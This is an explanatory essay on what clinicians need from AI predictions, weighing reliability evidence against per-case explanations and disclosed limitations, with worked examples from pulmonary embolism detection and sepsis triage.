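# Reliability, explanations and disclosed limitations: what clinicians want from AI predictions and how they act on them

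## AI predictions in clinical work, and what a clinician can be told about them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Early systems applied rules that people had written. Many current ones use machine learning to derive their output from patterns in the records or images of earlier patients. The clinician can disagree with the output, and is normally responsible for the decision either way. Developers, hospitals and regulators therefore have to decide what to tell clinicians about the software, such as how often it is right, why it gave a particular output, or where it tends to fail.

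*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes how a large academic health system uses AI to check chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Software cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration processes each scan as it arrives. If it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious region. If the radiologist then goes through the several hundred images and sees no clot, they must decide whether to report one. Missing an embolism is dangerous because more than 30% of patients die without treatment, compared with fewer than 10% with proper treatment. Treating a patient who doesn't have one is also risky because the usual treatment is blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

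Disagreement of this kind is routine. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists through the software's introduction and the years after. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the software's flags for a clot and 97% of its negative results. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. Ethicists have proposed three ways to handle such a conflict: the clinician defers to the software, overrules it, or asks a second human. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, find none adequate as a general rule, partly because the clinician and the software may both be wrong, or both partly right.

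Estimates of how many clinicians use AI depend on which tools are counted. The publisher Elsevier, which also supplies decision support, surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Its *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026) reports that 49% use AI for work. Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), reports that this is 23 percentage points higher than in 2024, and that more physicians (57%) than nurses (41%) use AI. The newspaper Business Standard reported from the same survey that 37% of respondents called AI tools trustworthy, ranging from 19% in the United States to 54% in Japan.

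Those numbers cover far more than predictions about patients. Among the respondents who use AI, 56% often use general tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% often use tools made for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the US physicians who answered the question had at least one AI application in their practice, mostly for summaries and paperwork, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' medical questions. Usage logs show that its monthly active users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions.

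### Reliability, explanation and limitations

Reliability is how often a system's outputs are right when tested on patients like those clinicians use it for. For a yes-or-no output, testers usually report sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.88 and a pooled specificity of 0.86 for software that looks for lung clots. At those rates, the software misses 12 of every 100 patients with a clot and raises a false alarm for 14 of every 100 without one.

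A radiologist who sees the orange alert most wants to know the chance that it is right. That depends on how common clots are among the patients scanned, as well as on the software's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a clot. The software flags 88 of them, along with 126 of the 900 who have no clot, so only 41% of its flags are right, compared with 98% of its "no clot" outputs. If 300 of every 1,000 have a clot, the same software produces 264 true flags and 98 false ones, and 73% of its flags are right. It is therefore not surprising that radiologists agreed with the flags less often than with the all-clears. Without knowing how many of the flags were correct, it is impossible to judge whether 84% agreement with them was too much, too little or about right.

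Other systems give a probability instead of a yes or no, so their calibration matters too. A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. A system can rank patients correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if a model reports double each patient's true risk, showing 10% as 20% and 30% as 60%, a doctor who treats everyone above 15% will treat many people unnecessarily.

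All these measures describe the patients in the test. The clot software's developers trained it on more than 15,000 expert-annotated scans. A model can do well on new scans from the hospitals that supplied its training scans and worse on scans from elsewhere, where the machines, patients or reasons for ordering a scan differ. External validation means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it. It is the more informative test for a clinician at a new hospital, although it does not include that hospital's own patients.

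An explanation is information about why the system gave this output for this patient. It can be a highlighted region of an image, a list of the factors that most influenced the output, or a written rationale. For the orange alert, it is the heat map. The radiologist can look at the marked spot and may find a clot they had overlooked, or a blur from the patient's breathing that could be mistaken for one. A sensitivity figure can't help them check a single case this way. But an explanation can be incorrect when the prediction is correct, and vice versa. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, cites research on both cases.

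Disclosure of limitations means telling users where, or for whom, a system is untested, less accurate or likely to fail. For example, the same alert might come with a notice that the training data included hardly any patients with chronic kidney disease, which the radiologist's patient has. Developers can put such a notice on the screen or in a model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. A disclosed limitation can also be a reliability figure, as in "Sensitivity falls to 0.70 in patients with kidney disease." If the notice is instead "Nobody has tested this in patients with kidney disease," the radiologist has to decide without a figure how much to trust the flag, which may be as good as any other or worthless.

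### Trust, preference and reliance

Researchers who want to know which information serves clinicians best have measured three different things, often under overlapping names.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. The 37% in Elsevier's survey is a measure of trust.

Importance ratings are a poor guide to what clinicians would choose when they cannot have everything, because respondents can call every item important. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of physicians said that validation of safety and efficacy would matter for adopting AI, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Asked what would raise their confidence, 64% of Elsevier's respondents chose ease of use, 63% comprehensiveness, 62% safety, 61% transparency and 60% high-quality sources. These percentages are too close together to rank the five features. Choice experiments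 avoid this problem by making people pick between products that are better on one feature and worse on another, but these choices are still stated preferences and may differ from what people do at work.

Reliance is whether a clinician acts on an AI system's output. Raees and Papangelis explain why it can differ from trust. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without checking whether it is right. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between physicians' actions and ratings in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, which recorded treatment choice and confidence separately. In one scenario, 23 of 32 physicians switched to the treatment that a model's prediction favored. They then learned that the model's training data had included no similar patients.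 Their confidence dropped, which on a questionnaire alone would have suggested that the warning worked, but only three changed treatment again.

Reliance is hard to observe because a radiologist who has already spotted a clot will agree with the AI's flag without relying on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore assumes that the researcher knows what the person predicted before seeing the AI's prediction. Most experiments in the Raees and Papangelis review meet that condition by asking for a decision, showing the advice, and asking again. Hospital records rarely contain the first decision. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30% of clot flags in the software's first year and 12% by the second. They leave open whether the radiologists learned when the flags were right or developed automation bias, the habit of deferring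 to a machine without checking it.

The effect on patients depends on which AI outputs the clinician follows. Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is following the right outputs and overriding the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis argue that neither trust ratings nor simple agreement rates show whether reliance is appropriate. Their evidence comes mostly from outside medicine (20 of the 22 experiments used laypeople), so it supports the definitions better than any estimate of how clinicians behave. Their point about agreement rates doesn't depend on that evidence, because an agreement rate counts every output followed, whether right or wrong.

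### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no output on 100 cases and is right on 80. A clinician follows 76 of the 80 right outputs and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output gives the right one, so the clinician is right 86 times, more often than the system alone. The developer then adds information to the screen, perhaps a fluent written rationale, and the clinician finds it so convincing that they accept every output.

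| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs followed | 76 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outputs accepted | 86 | 100 |
| Correct decisions | 86 | 80 |

(The two 86s in the "before" column are a coincidence: the clinician accepted 76 right outputs and 10 wrong ones.)

The clinician now accepts 14 more outputs, but the score has fallen by six. Under-reliance has disappeared, since the clinician no longer rejects four correct outputs, but over-reliance has doubled from 10 cases to 20. A trust questionnaire would probably record an improvement, and so would a study that counted only how often clinicians accepted the system's outputs.

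The acceptance rate alone does not determine a clinician's score. If the system's own score is 80, a clinician who overrides 14 outputs could score anywhere from 66, if all 14 were right, to 94, if all 14 were wrong. The range narrows with fewer overrides, and a clinician who accepts every output scores 80. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) sets out this pattern in general form. Overriding raises the score only when it removes more errors than it adds, so a clinician who overrides 20 right outputs and only five wrong ones scores 65 and would do better to accept everything.

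Physicians both accept wrong AI outputs and reject correct ones, but not equally often. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), over-reliance was 23.9% and rejection of correct outputs was 4.6% for an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. Although the title refers to trust, these figures measure reliance, which the researchers assessed by comparing reliance rankings with the correct answers. The agent did better on the two errors combined than a version of the model without the agentic functions, but physicians still accepted many wrong outputs. For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which is not a clinical study, recommends reporting people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. In one of its experiments, adding an explanation to the prediction made participants more confident but no more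 accurate.

The tally of 100 cases gives every error the same weight, although a missed clot and an unnecessary course of blood thinners are different harms. A hospital might accept a lower total score in exchange for fewer missed clots. Scoring the cases this way also requires each one to have a right answer. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which that is doubtful. The patient is 75 and has a small clot, kidney disease and a history of bleeding. The software recommends full-dose blood thinners, but the physician would rather hold off and monitor the patient closely. The evidence on such small clots is mixed and the guidelines leave the decision to the physician, so even after the patient recovers it may be impossible to say who was right.

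## The view that proven reliability is enough

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) defines reliabilism as the view that clinicians need good evidence that an AI system works, but don't need an explanation of how it works. Reliabilists argue that machine-learning models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and that doctors already use many interventions nobody fully understands. The argument matters most for black boxes, which are models, such as deep neural networks, with so many parameters that no person can follow the steps from a patient's data to the output.

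### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made an influential case for reliabilism in 2019. According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026), London puts accuracy ahead of rationales because medicine often succeeds without a robust causal model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabilizer for more than half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

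Confidence in a mechanism has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group, and the researchers stopped it early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had a rationale convincing enough to attract funding.

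London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an older patient with several illnesses may be unable to say why, and an equally qualified colleague might do something else. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand therefore harms patients. If a hospital replaced clot-detection software with a sensitivity of 0.88 with a transparent model at 0.80, it would miss eight more of every 100 clots.

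That drawback arises only where the transparent model is less accurate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point to a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms. Transparent models are more likely to be less accurate with images or genetic sequences, where each case has a huge number of inputs, than with a few items from a patient's record. London's point about accuracy is therefore stronger for chest scans than for a risk score based on age and blood pressure.

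A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a popular counterexample. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. Hospitals typically send asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowers their death rate. Using the ranking to decide who could go home would therefore be dangerous. London replies that the network's predictions were correct for patients under usual care, which was all its data covered. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who would die without that care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been validated for, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. This works once somebody has noticed that the two prediction tasks differ, and reading the factors in a simple model is one way to notice.

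### Trusting a process with a good record

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors are justified in believing an output that nobody can trace if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. For example, doctors are justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose calculated by software is right if the software is reliable in this sense. A lucky run of correct doses is not enough, because it gives less reason to expect the next dose to be right than a reliable process does.

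Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the system's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They test its robustness, to see whether a result reflects something real or is an artifact of the model.
- The system, or others like it, has a history of successful or failed use.
- Experts in the field have judged it sound.

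The list can be extended, and in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) they accept that it could include estimates of a model's uncertainty. They are less clear about transparency. Their theory is meant to work without it, but at one point they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

They also limit what reliability can justify. A reliable system might warn that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One physician gives antibiotics at once. Another, worried about side effects, waits for the first symptoms. Both can believe the warning, and its reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), a recent defense of trust without understanding, similarly argues that a model nobody can explain still deserves trust if it is reliable and if there is an acceptable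 ethical justification for how its benefits and harms fall on people. When software ranks patients for donated kidneys, for example, good predictions alone don't make the ranking fair.

Evidence-based medicine provides another argument for reliabilism. It ranks randomized trials above reasoning from mechanisms, since a mechanism suggests that a treatment should work and a trial shows whether it does. On this view, an explanation of a model's output is like a mechanism, valuable only if it improves performance or trust. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They argue that developers should evaluate every system thoroughly, and that whether a system also needs explanations is a separate question. This seems right, because London's examples show that a plausible mechanism can't replace a trial, but not that a clinician who already has the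 trial results would gain nothing from an explanation. To reach that conclusion, reliabilists need a further argument about how good the available explanations are.

### How software explains a model after the fact

That argument concerns post hoc explanations, which a program produces after a black box has made its prediction. It does not apply to a model simple enough to read, such as a short points score, because the model is itself the explanation. Babic, Gerke and colleagues draw this distinction in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) and criticize only post hoc explanations.

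Many of these explanations come from a second, simpler model. A well-known method called LIME builds one for a single patient, roughly as follows:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's data, for example with a slightly faster pulse or a slightly lower oxygen level.
2. It runs each copy through the black box and records the output.
3. It fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the factors, to those outputs. The copies most like the real patient count most.
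4. It shows the clinician the factors with the largest weights.

The altered patients don't exist, so they have no outcomes to learn from. The program instead fits the second model to the black box's predictions, without checking whether they are true.

The two models' predictions can differ in several ways. Suppose a black box calculates a patient's risk, in percent, by squaring a blood-test value. A patient with a value of 3 gets a risk of 9%. Near that value, a straight line that adds 6 percentage points per unit fits well. At 3.5, the line gives 12% and the black box 12.25%. At 8, the line gives 39% and the black box 64%, so a doctor who learned from the first patient that "each unit adds 6 points" would be off by 25 points. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu make the same point geometrically, noting that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere.

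The explanation can also be wrong for an individual patient. If pulse and temperature rise and fall together in the altered copies, a simple model that relies only on temperature may fit almost as well as one that relies only on pulse, even if the black box ignores temperature. The simple model then reproduces the prediction accurately but gives the clinician the wrong reason for it.

SHAP, another common method, divides a prediction among the factors. Suppose the average patient's predicted risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%. If the program adds the patient's low oxygen first, the risk rises by 5 points, and the fast pulse then adds 15. In the other order, the pulse adds 10 and the oxygen adds 10. SHAP averages over the orders, so oxygen gets 7.5 points and pulse gets 12.5. These sum to the 20-point difference, but the black box may not have reached its prediction by adding separate amounts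 for oxygen and pulse.

Heat maps on scans usually come from the network itself, without a second model, but they have problems too. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) describes how background noise or a slight movement of a lead can shift the highlighted part of a heart tracing while the prediction stays the same. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) cites research in which the maps from two methods barely depended on the model's parameters, so they couldn't reveal much about its reasoning.

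Babic and colleagues call what users get from such explanations "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the black box better. Durán and Jongsma add that the explaining program can be as opaque as the model, so a doctor who distrusts the model for its opacity has no better reason to trust the program. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a more limited conclusion in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations help people study a model's general behavior, but not that they help with a single case, because users too often have only intuition to tell a sensible explanation from a bad one.

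Cinà and colleagues think this last objection applies mainly to images. When a heat map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same spot. An explanation that lists body mass index and blood glucose is easier to judge because a clinician knows what both mean. The clinician can decide whether those reasons make sense, but the list doesn't show that the black box used them.

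The most direct defense of post hoc explanations accepts that they are approximations. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments. Critics sometimes argue that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, since a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary, but the error could still be too small to matter to a clinician. Experiments on how much it matters in practice have had mixed results so far.

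*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable model doesn't show how the world works. London gives the example of a hospital readmissions model that associated a negative cocaine test in the record with a higher chance of return. Knowing this doesn't help a doctor decide what to do for the patient, even though it is true of the model.

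### How far the comparison with drugs holds

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) links the many calls for randomized trials of medical AI to the influence of the comparison with drugs. But most doctors who prescribe paracetamol have not read the trials. They trust the institutions that tested and approved it, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu acknowledge, so the comparison holds only if institutions test AI as thoroughly. When Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021, most AI devices had reached the US market through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device and usually no clinical trial. They wanted more trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Until a system has been through a trial, its clearance gives a doctor much less information than a drug's approval does.

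A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while a model's predictions depend on local equipment and record-keeping. Laboratories in some countries report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per deciliter, where a healthy result is about 1. Others use micromoles per liter, where the same result is about 88. If a hospital switched from the first unit to the second without converting the model's input, the model would treat healthy kidneys as failing. New diagnostic codes can have subtler effects, as can the differences between hospitals that external validation is meant to catch. *Implementation of AI in Precision Medicine* (2025), a review, cites studies in which models from one institution performed inconsistently in other health settings. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a New York cancer center and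 a Copenhagen hospital.

Cinà and colleagues prefer to compare AI with a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to control the ways it can fail. Durán and Jongsma argue the opposite by pointing out that physicians remain responsible for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Both comparisons are reasonable, and together they suggest that users need to know how a machine fails more than they need to know its full mechanism. Durán and Jongsma ask for something close to this when they say physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough.

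### From the average to the patient

A drug trial measures an average effect in a defined population, and a validation study measures average accuracy, but neither directly shows how well the drug or system will work for one patient. A system that is right for 900 of 1,000 patients could be right for 874 of 950 ordinary patients (92%) but only 26 of 50 patients with a rare condition (52%). Its overall accuracy of 90% would be no use to a clinician treating a patient with that condition, for whom the output would be little better than a coin toss.

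The same problem arises with drugs, because doctors' patients often differ from those in the trials. A model can also go wrong because it lacks information about the individual patient. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) warns that even a high-quality model can make an unacceptable recommendation if it relies on the wrong time horizon or an incomplete record. If the record omits a recent hemorrhage, a clinician who knows about it has a good reason to override advice to start blood thinners, however reliable the system is on average.

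Reliabilists can answer much of this with more testing. London wants developers to validate systems on several data sets and find the conditions under which accuracy breaks down. Prospective trials should compare a system with standard care before hospitals adopt it, and auditors should keep checking its accuracy afterwards as conditions change. If a system's average accuracy hides poor results for one group, reliabilists would measure its accuracy for that group.

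The difficulty is that this takes many cases. If a hospital audits 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a clot, and the software finds 88 of the clots, the hospital can be fairly confident that the true sensitivity is between about 80% and 93%. If only five of those clots were in patients with kidney disease and the software found four, the plausible range for that group is roughly 38% to 96%. Auditors also need to know which scans truly show a clot, and they may never count one that both the software and the radiologist missed.

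Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could help in the meantime. A clinician who sees that a model has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless can distrust that prediction and report the problem long before an audit has enough cases to reveal it. But this depends on the explanation accurately reflecting how the model made its prediction, and a misleading one could just as easily lead the clinician to look for a fault that isn't there.

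## The view that clinicians need reasons

The philosopher Sune Holm (2023) calls reliabilism the Validation View and defends its rival, the Explanation View. On this view, clinicians can justifiably use an opaque system's output only if they have access to an explanation of why the system produced it. Supporters make four main arguments. Reasons let clinicians check an output against facts that the system lacks. Clinicians answer for their decisions and must be able to justify them. They also owe patients an account that the patients can contest. Finally, reasons can show that a model relies on an irrelevant feature.

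In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers from both sides of the debate and found no consensus or trend toward one. They conclude that none of the arguments makes explanations necessary as long as a clinician, not the software, decides. But the arguments call for different kinds of explanation, and a good reliability record addresses some of these arguments much better than others.

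### Readable models and added explanations

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue that a model clinicians understand can be a better choice than a more accurate black box. People often use such arguments to defend adding post hoc explanations to black boxes, but Hatherley and colleagues, like other critics, don't think these explanations remove the problem of opacity.

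Hatherley and colleagues mainly argue that accuracy helps patients only through what clinicians do with the outputs. Experts often reject an algorithm because it seems opaque or because they have seen it make even a minor mistake. Suppose doctors alone are right in 75 of 100 cases and a black box is right in 90. If the doctors follow the black box in only 40 cases, picked more or less at random, and use their own judgment in the rest, they will be right in about 81. If an interpretable model is right in 86 and they follow it in 80 cases, they will be right in about 84. London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice," and Hatherley and colleagues say the same of a blanket preference for accuracy.

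This result depends on the numbers. If the readable model were right only 80% of the time, the doctors would score 79, and the black box would be the better choice. Reluctance can also fade, as it did among the radiologists who came to reject far fewer clot alerts. The argument is a good reason to test doctors and software together, but it doesn't show in advance which model will do better.

The readable stroke model showed that a model can be readable without being less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argues that readability can even improve accuracy, because developers who can see how a model works can prepare the data better for the next version. Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. That is true, but developers have to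 choose from the few models they have trained on limited data, and the simplest of those may do best on new patients.

None of this justifies attaching a heat map to a neural network. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) accept that built-in explanations are generally more accurate than approximations, but they think approximations still have value. They call explainability an ethical prerequisite for systems that support critical medical decisions. For black boxes, that position has to rest on the four arguments.

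### Checking an output against the patient

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, describe an invented case that draws on documented problems with real sepsis software. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. Triage software rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. The software relies heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis, but she takes beta-blockers, which slow the pulse.

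If the screen had listed "normal pulse" as the main reason for the low rating, a clinician who knew about the beta-blockers would have had reason to doubt the rating. Clinicians often have information that a model lacks. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven intensive care doctors and nurses, who stressed what they learn by standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient. A patient with good numbers may be delirious and need constant attention. A blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some.

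Amann and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a system works from explanations of a single output. Laboratory tests have only the first kind, because we know the chemistry but can't explain an individual result. For the woman with sepsis, a general description would show that the software uses pulse, which might be enough to alert a careful clinician. Only an explanation of her result could show whether her pulse determined it.

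A readable model makes this check easy. A score might give two points for a fast pulse and one for confusion, and a total of three might mean calling a senior doctor. The woman scores one, for confusion. A clinician who suspects that the drug is hiding a fast pulse can add the two points and see that she would reach the threshold. With a black box that only lists influential factors, the clinician would have to run the software again with a different pulse to find this out.

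This is why Mattioli and Pelillo prefer counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the output, to heat maps. Their example is a pneumonia detector that shows the patient's chest X-ray altered just enough to change the diagnosis. Its developers tested it on laypeople, so the results are weak evidence about clinicians. Mattioli and Pelillo also want explanations to help clinicians decide how to treat the patient, which is harder because changing the output doesn't necessarily change the disease. The beta-blockers, for example, lowered the woman's estimated risk without treating her infection.

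Hatherley and colleagues also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system arrived at a judgment, from a justification, which shows why the judgment is a good one. For example, a highlighted area on a breast scan gives a physician who disagrees with the "high risk" label little reason to accept it, even if the area looks relevant.

A reliability record can't replace this kind of check. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A blood test shows raised lactate, which multiplies the odds by four and raises the chance to 50%. The software then issues an alert. If the alert is based on equally strong evidence that the doctor hasn't considered, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the chance to 80%. If it is based on the same lactate result, the chance is still about 50%. The software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, so the doctor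 needs to know what the alert is based on.

Of the four arguments, this is the strongest one for explaining each output to clinicians. It is also the most demanding, because the explanation must be faithful to the model and the clinician must have time to use it. Amann and colleagues concede that physicians will rarely have time to analyse a disagreement in depth, and that explanations mostly expose systematic errors rather than random ones. Whether explanations help clinicians catch more errors has to be tested in experiments. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and write that the value of these methods still needs to be proven in practice.

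### Answering for the decision

After the woman in Ibrahim and Hudson's case goes into shock, somebody has to tell her or her family what happened. In the UK, a legal Duty of Candour requires healthcare providers to do this after a serious safety incident, and to apologize. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for decisions they make with the help of software. But the investigators can't find out why the software discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the software weighs symptoms. Doctors often don't know why a patient deteriorated, but they can usually investigate, and here the design of the software prevents that. Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler (2024), in *Percentages and reasons*, also see a conflict between relying on a black box and holding the physician ultimately responsible.

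Ibrahim and Hudson ask for the main features behind an output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's known limits or error rates for patients with that presentation. The last of these is information about reliability. They don't expect clinicians to explain a neural network's mathematics. They demand more when the risk to patients is higher, so they accept opaque software for predicting missed appointments but not for deciding who sees a doctor first.

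A reliability record would justify much of what a clinician does. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a decision should be judged by whether it was reasonable, since good decisions can turn out badly. A doctor could say that the software had performed well in patients like this one and that nothing in the examination contradicted it. Doctors already follow clinical guidelines on similar grounds, although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

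That defense is weaker in the sepsis case because the woman was confused, and investigators can't tell from an accuracy figure why the software gave her confusion so little weight. To find out, they would need the stored inputs, access to the model and a cooperative vendor, but they could spend days on it. So the duty to account for harm is a strong argument for software that experts can audit afterwards, and a weaker one for showing explanations to busy clinicians at triage.

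Legal risk also gives clinicians a motive to want reasons. They may have to justify following a wrong output or overriding a correct one, and Amann and colleagues worry that some will follow an opaque system dogmatically to avoid being questioned. Ibrahim and Hudson consider it unsustainable for clinicians to bear all the liability for systems they can't interpret, and want vendors to share it. But a rationale that protects a doctor in court may not help the patient. A plausible paragraph in the file might protect the doctor even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

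### What a patient can contest

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, start from the patient's side. (This is Søren Holm, not Sune.) European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. Ploug and Holm argue that such a right is empty if patients can't get the information they need to use it, and they list 13 items:

| What the patient may contest | What the patient can ask |
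| --- | --- |
| Use of personal data | Which types of data the system used, and where they came from |
| Bias | What data the developers trained it on, who labeled them, and which biases anyone tested for |
| Performance | How accurate the system is, how testers established this, which inputs mattered most, which other diagnoses were possible, and what would lead to a new decision |
| Division of labor | What the AI did, what the professionals did, and who is responsible |

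Most of this information concerns development, testing and responsibility. The request for the inputs that mattered most is the one that most clearly requires an explanation of the output. Ploug and Holm therefore maintain that contestability does not reduce accuracy. Clinicians would have to tell every patient when they had used AI advice, but would provide the other information only if a patient objected.

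*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists questions that a patient might reasonably ask. How good is the AI? Why did you follow its advice? Does its developer have a conflict of interest? A chart of influential factors answers none of these. It is also little help to a patient who asks why the diagnosis is X when a neighbor with the same symptoms has Y. A doctor who has compared the two diagnoses can explain what rules out Y, but software may report 77% for X and 10% for Y without giving a reason for the difference. Ploug and Holm came up with these questions themselves and did not take them from a patient survey.

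Some objections concern the system's goal. Amann and colleagues give the example of software designed to maximize survival, whose advice may not suit a patient who cares more about reducing suffering. Gerdes (2025) warns of a double paternalism in which the physician follows software that neither of them understands and the patient follows the physician. In an earlier paper, *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024), Gerdes calls for practical, non-exhaustive explanations that help physician and patient decide together, combined with validation in real clinical settings. In Amann and colleagues' example, the most useful explanation would be one sentence, the same for every patient, about what the software is designed to achieve.

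Opponents reply that informed consent has never required doctors to explain mechanisms, only risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen cite estimates that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. Patients can still contest a diagnosis without such an explanation, but not if the hospital can't tell them how accurate the software is or whether anyone has tested it on people like them. Contestability is therefore mainly an argument for disclosing reliability and limitations, though its defenders present it as an account of explainability.

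### Errors that good test results can hide

Researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built a model that was very good at identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays. According to Amann and colleagues, its performance dropped sharply at other hospitals. The model had learned to recognize the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients rather than signs of illness.

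Tests at the original hospital can miss this. Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients and 100 others, and uses one type of machine for 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. A model that predicts risk only from the type of machine used will classify 180 of the 200 patients correctly, or 90%. At a hospital with the same mix of patients that uses this type of machine for everyone, the model will label all 200 as high risk and be correct for only half of them.

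External validation would reveal the drop in accuracy but not its cause. An explanation could reveal the cause, and could do so before developers had paid for a trial. In this case, though, it is the developers who need the explanation, and Amann and colleagues note that explanations for developers can be more complex than those for clinicians. A heat map on a radiologist's screen might also reveal the problem if it highlighted a marker in the corner of the image, but a clinician who sees one case at a time would find it hard to notice a pattern across thousands.

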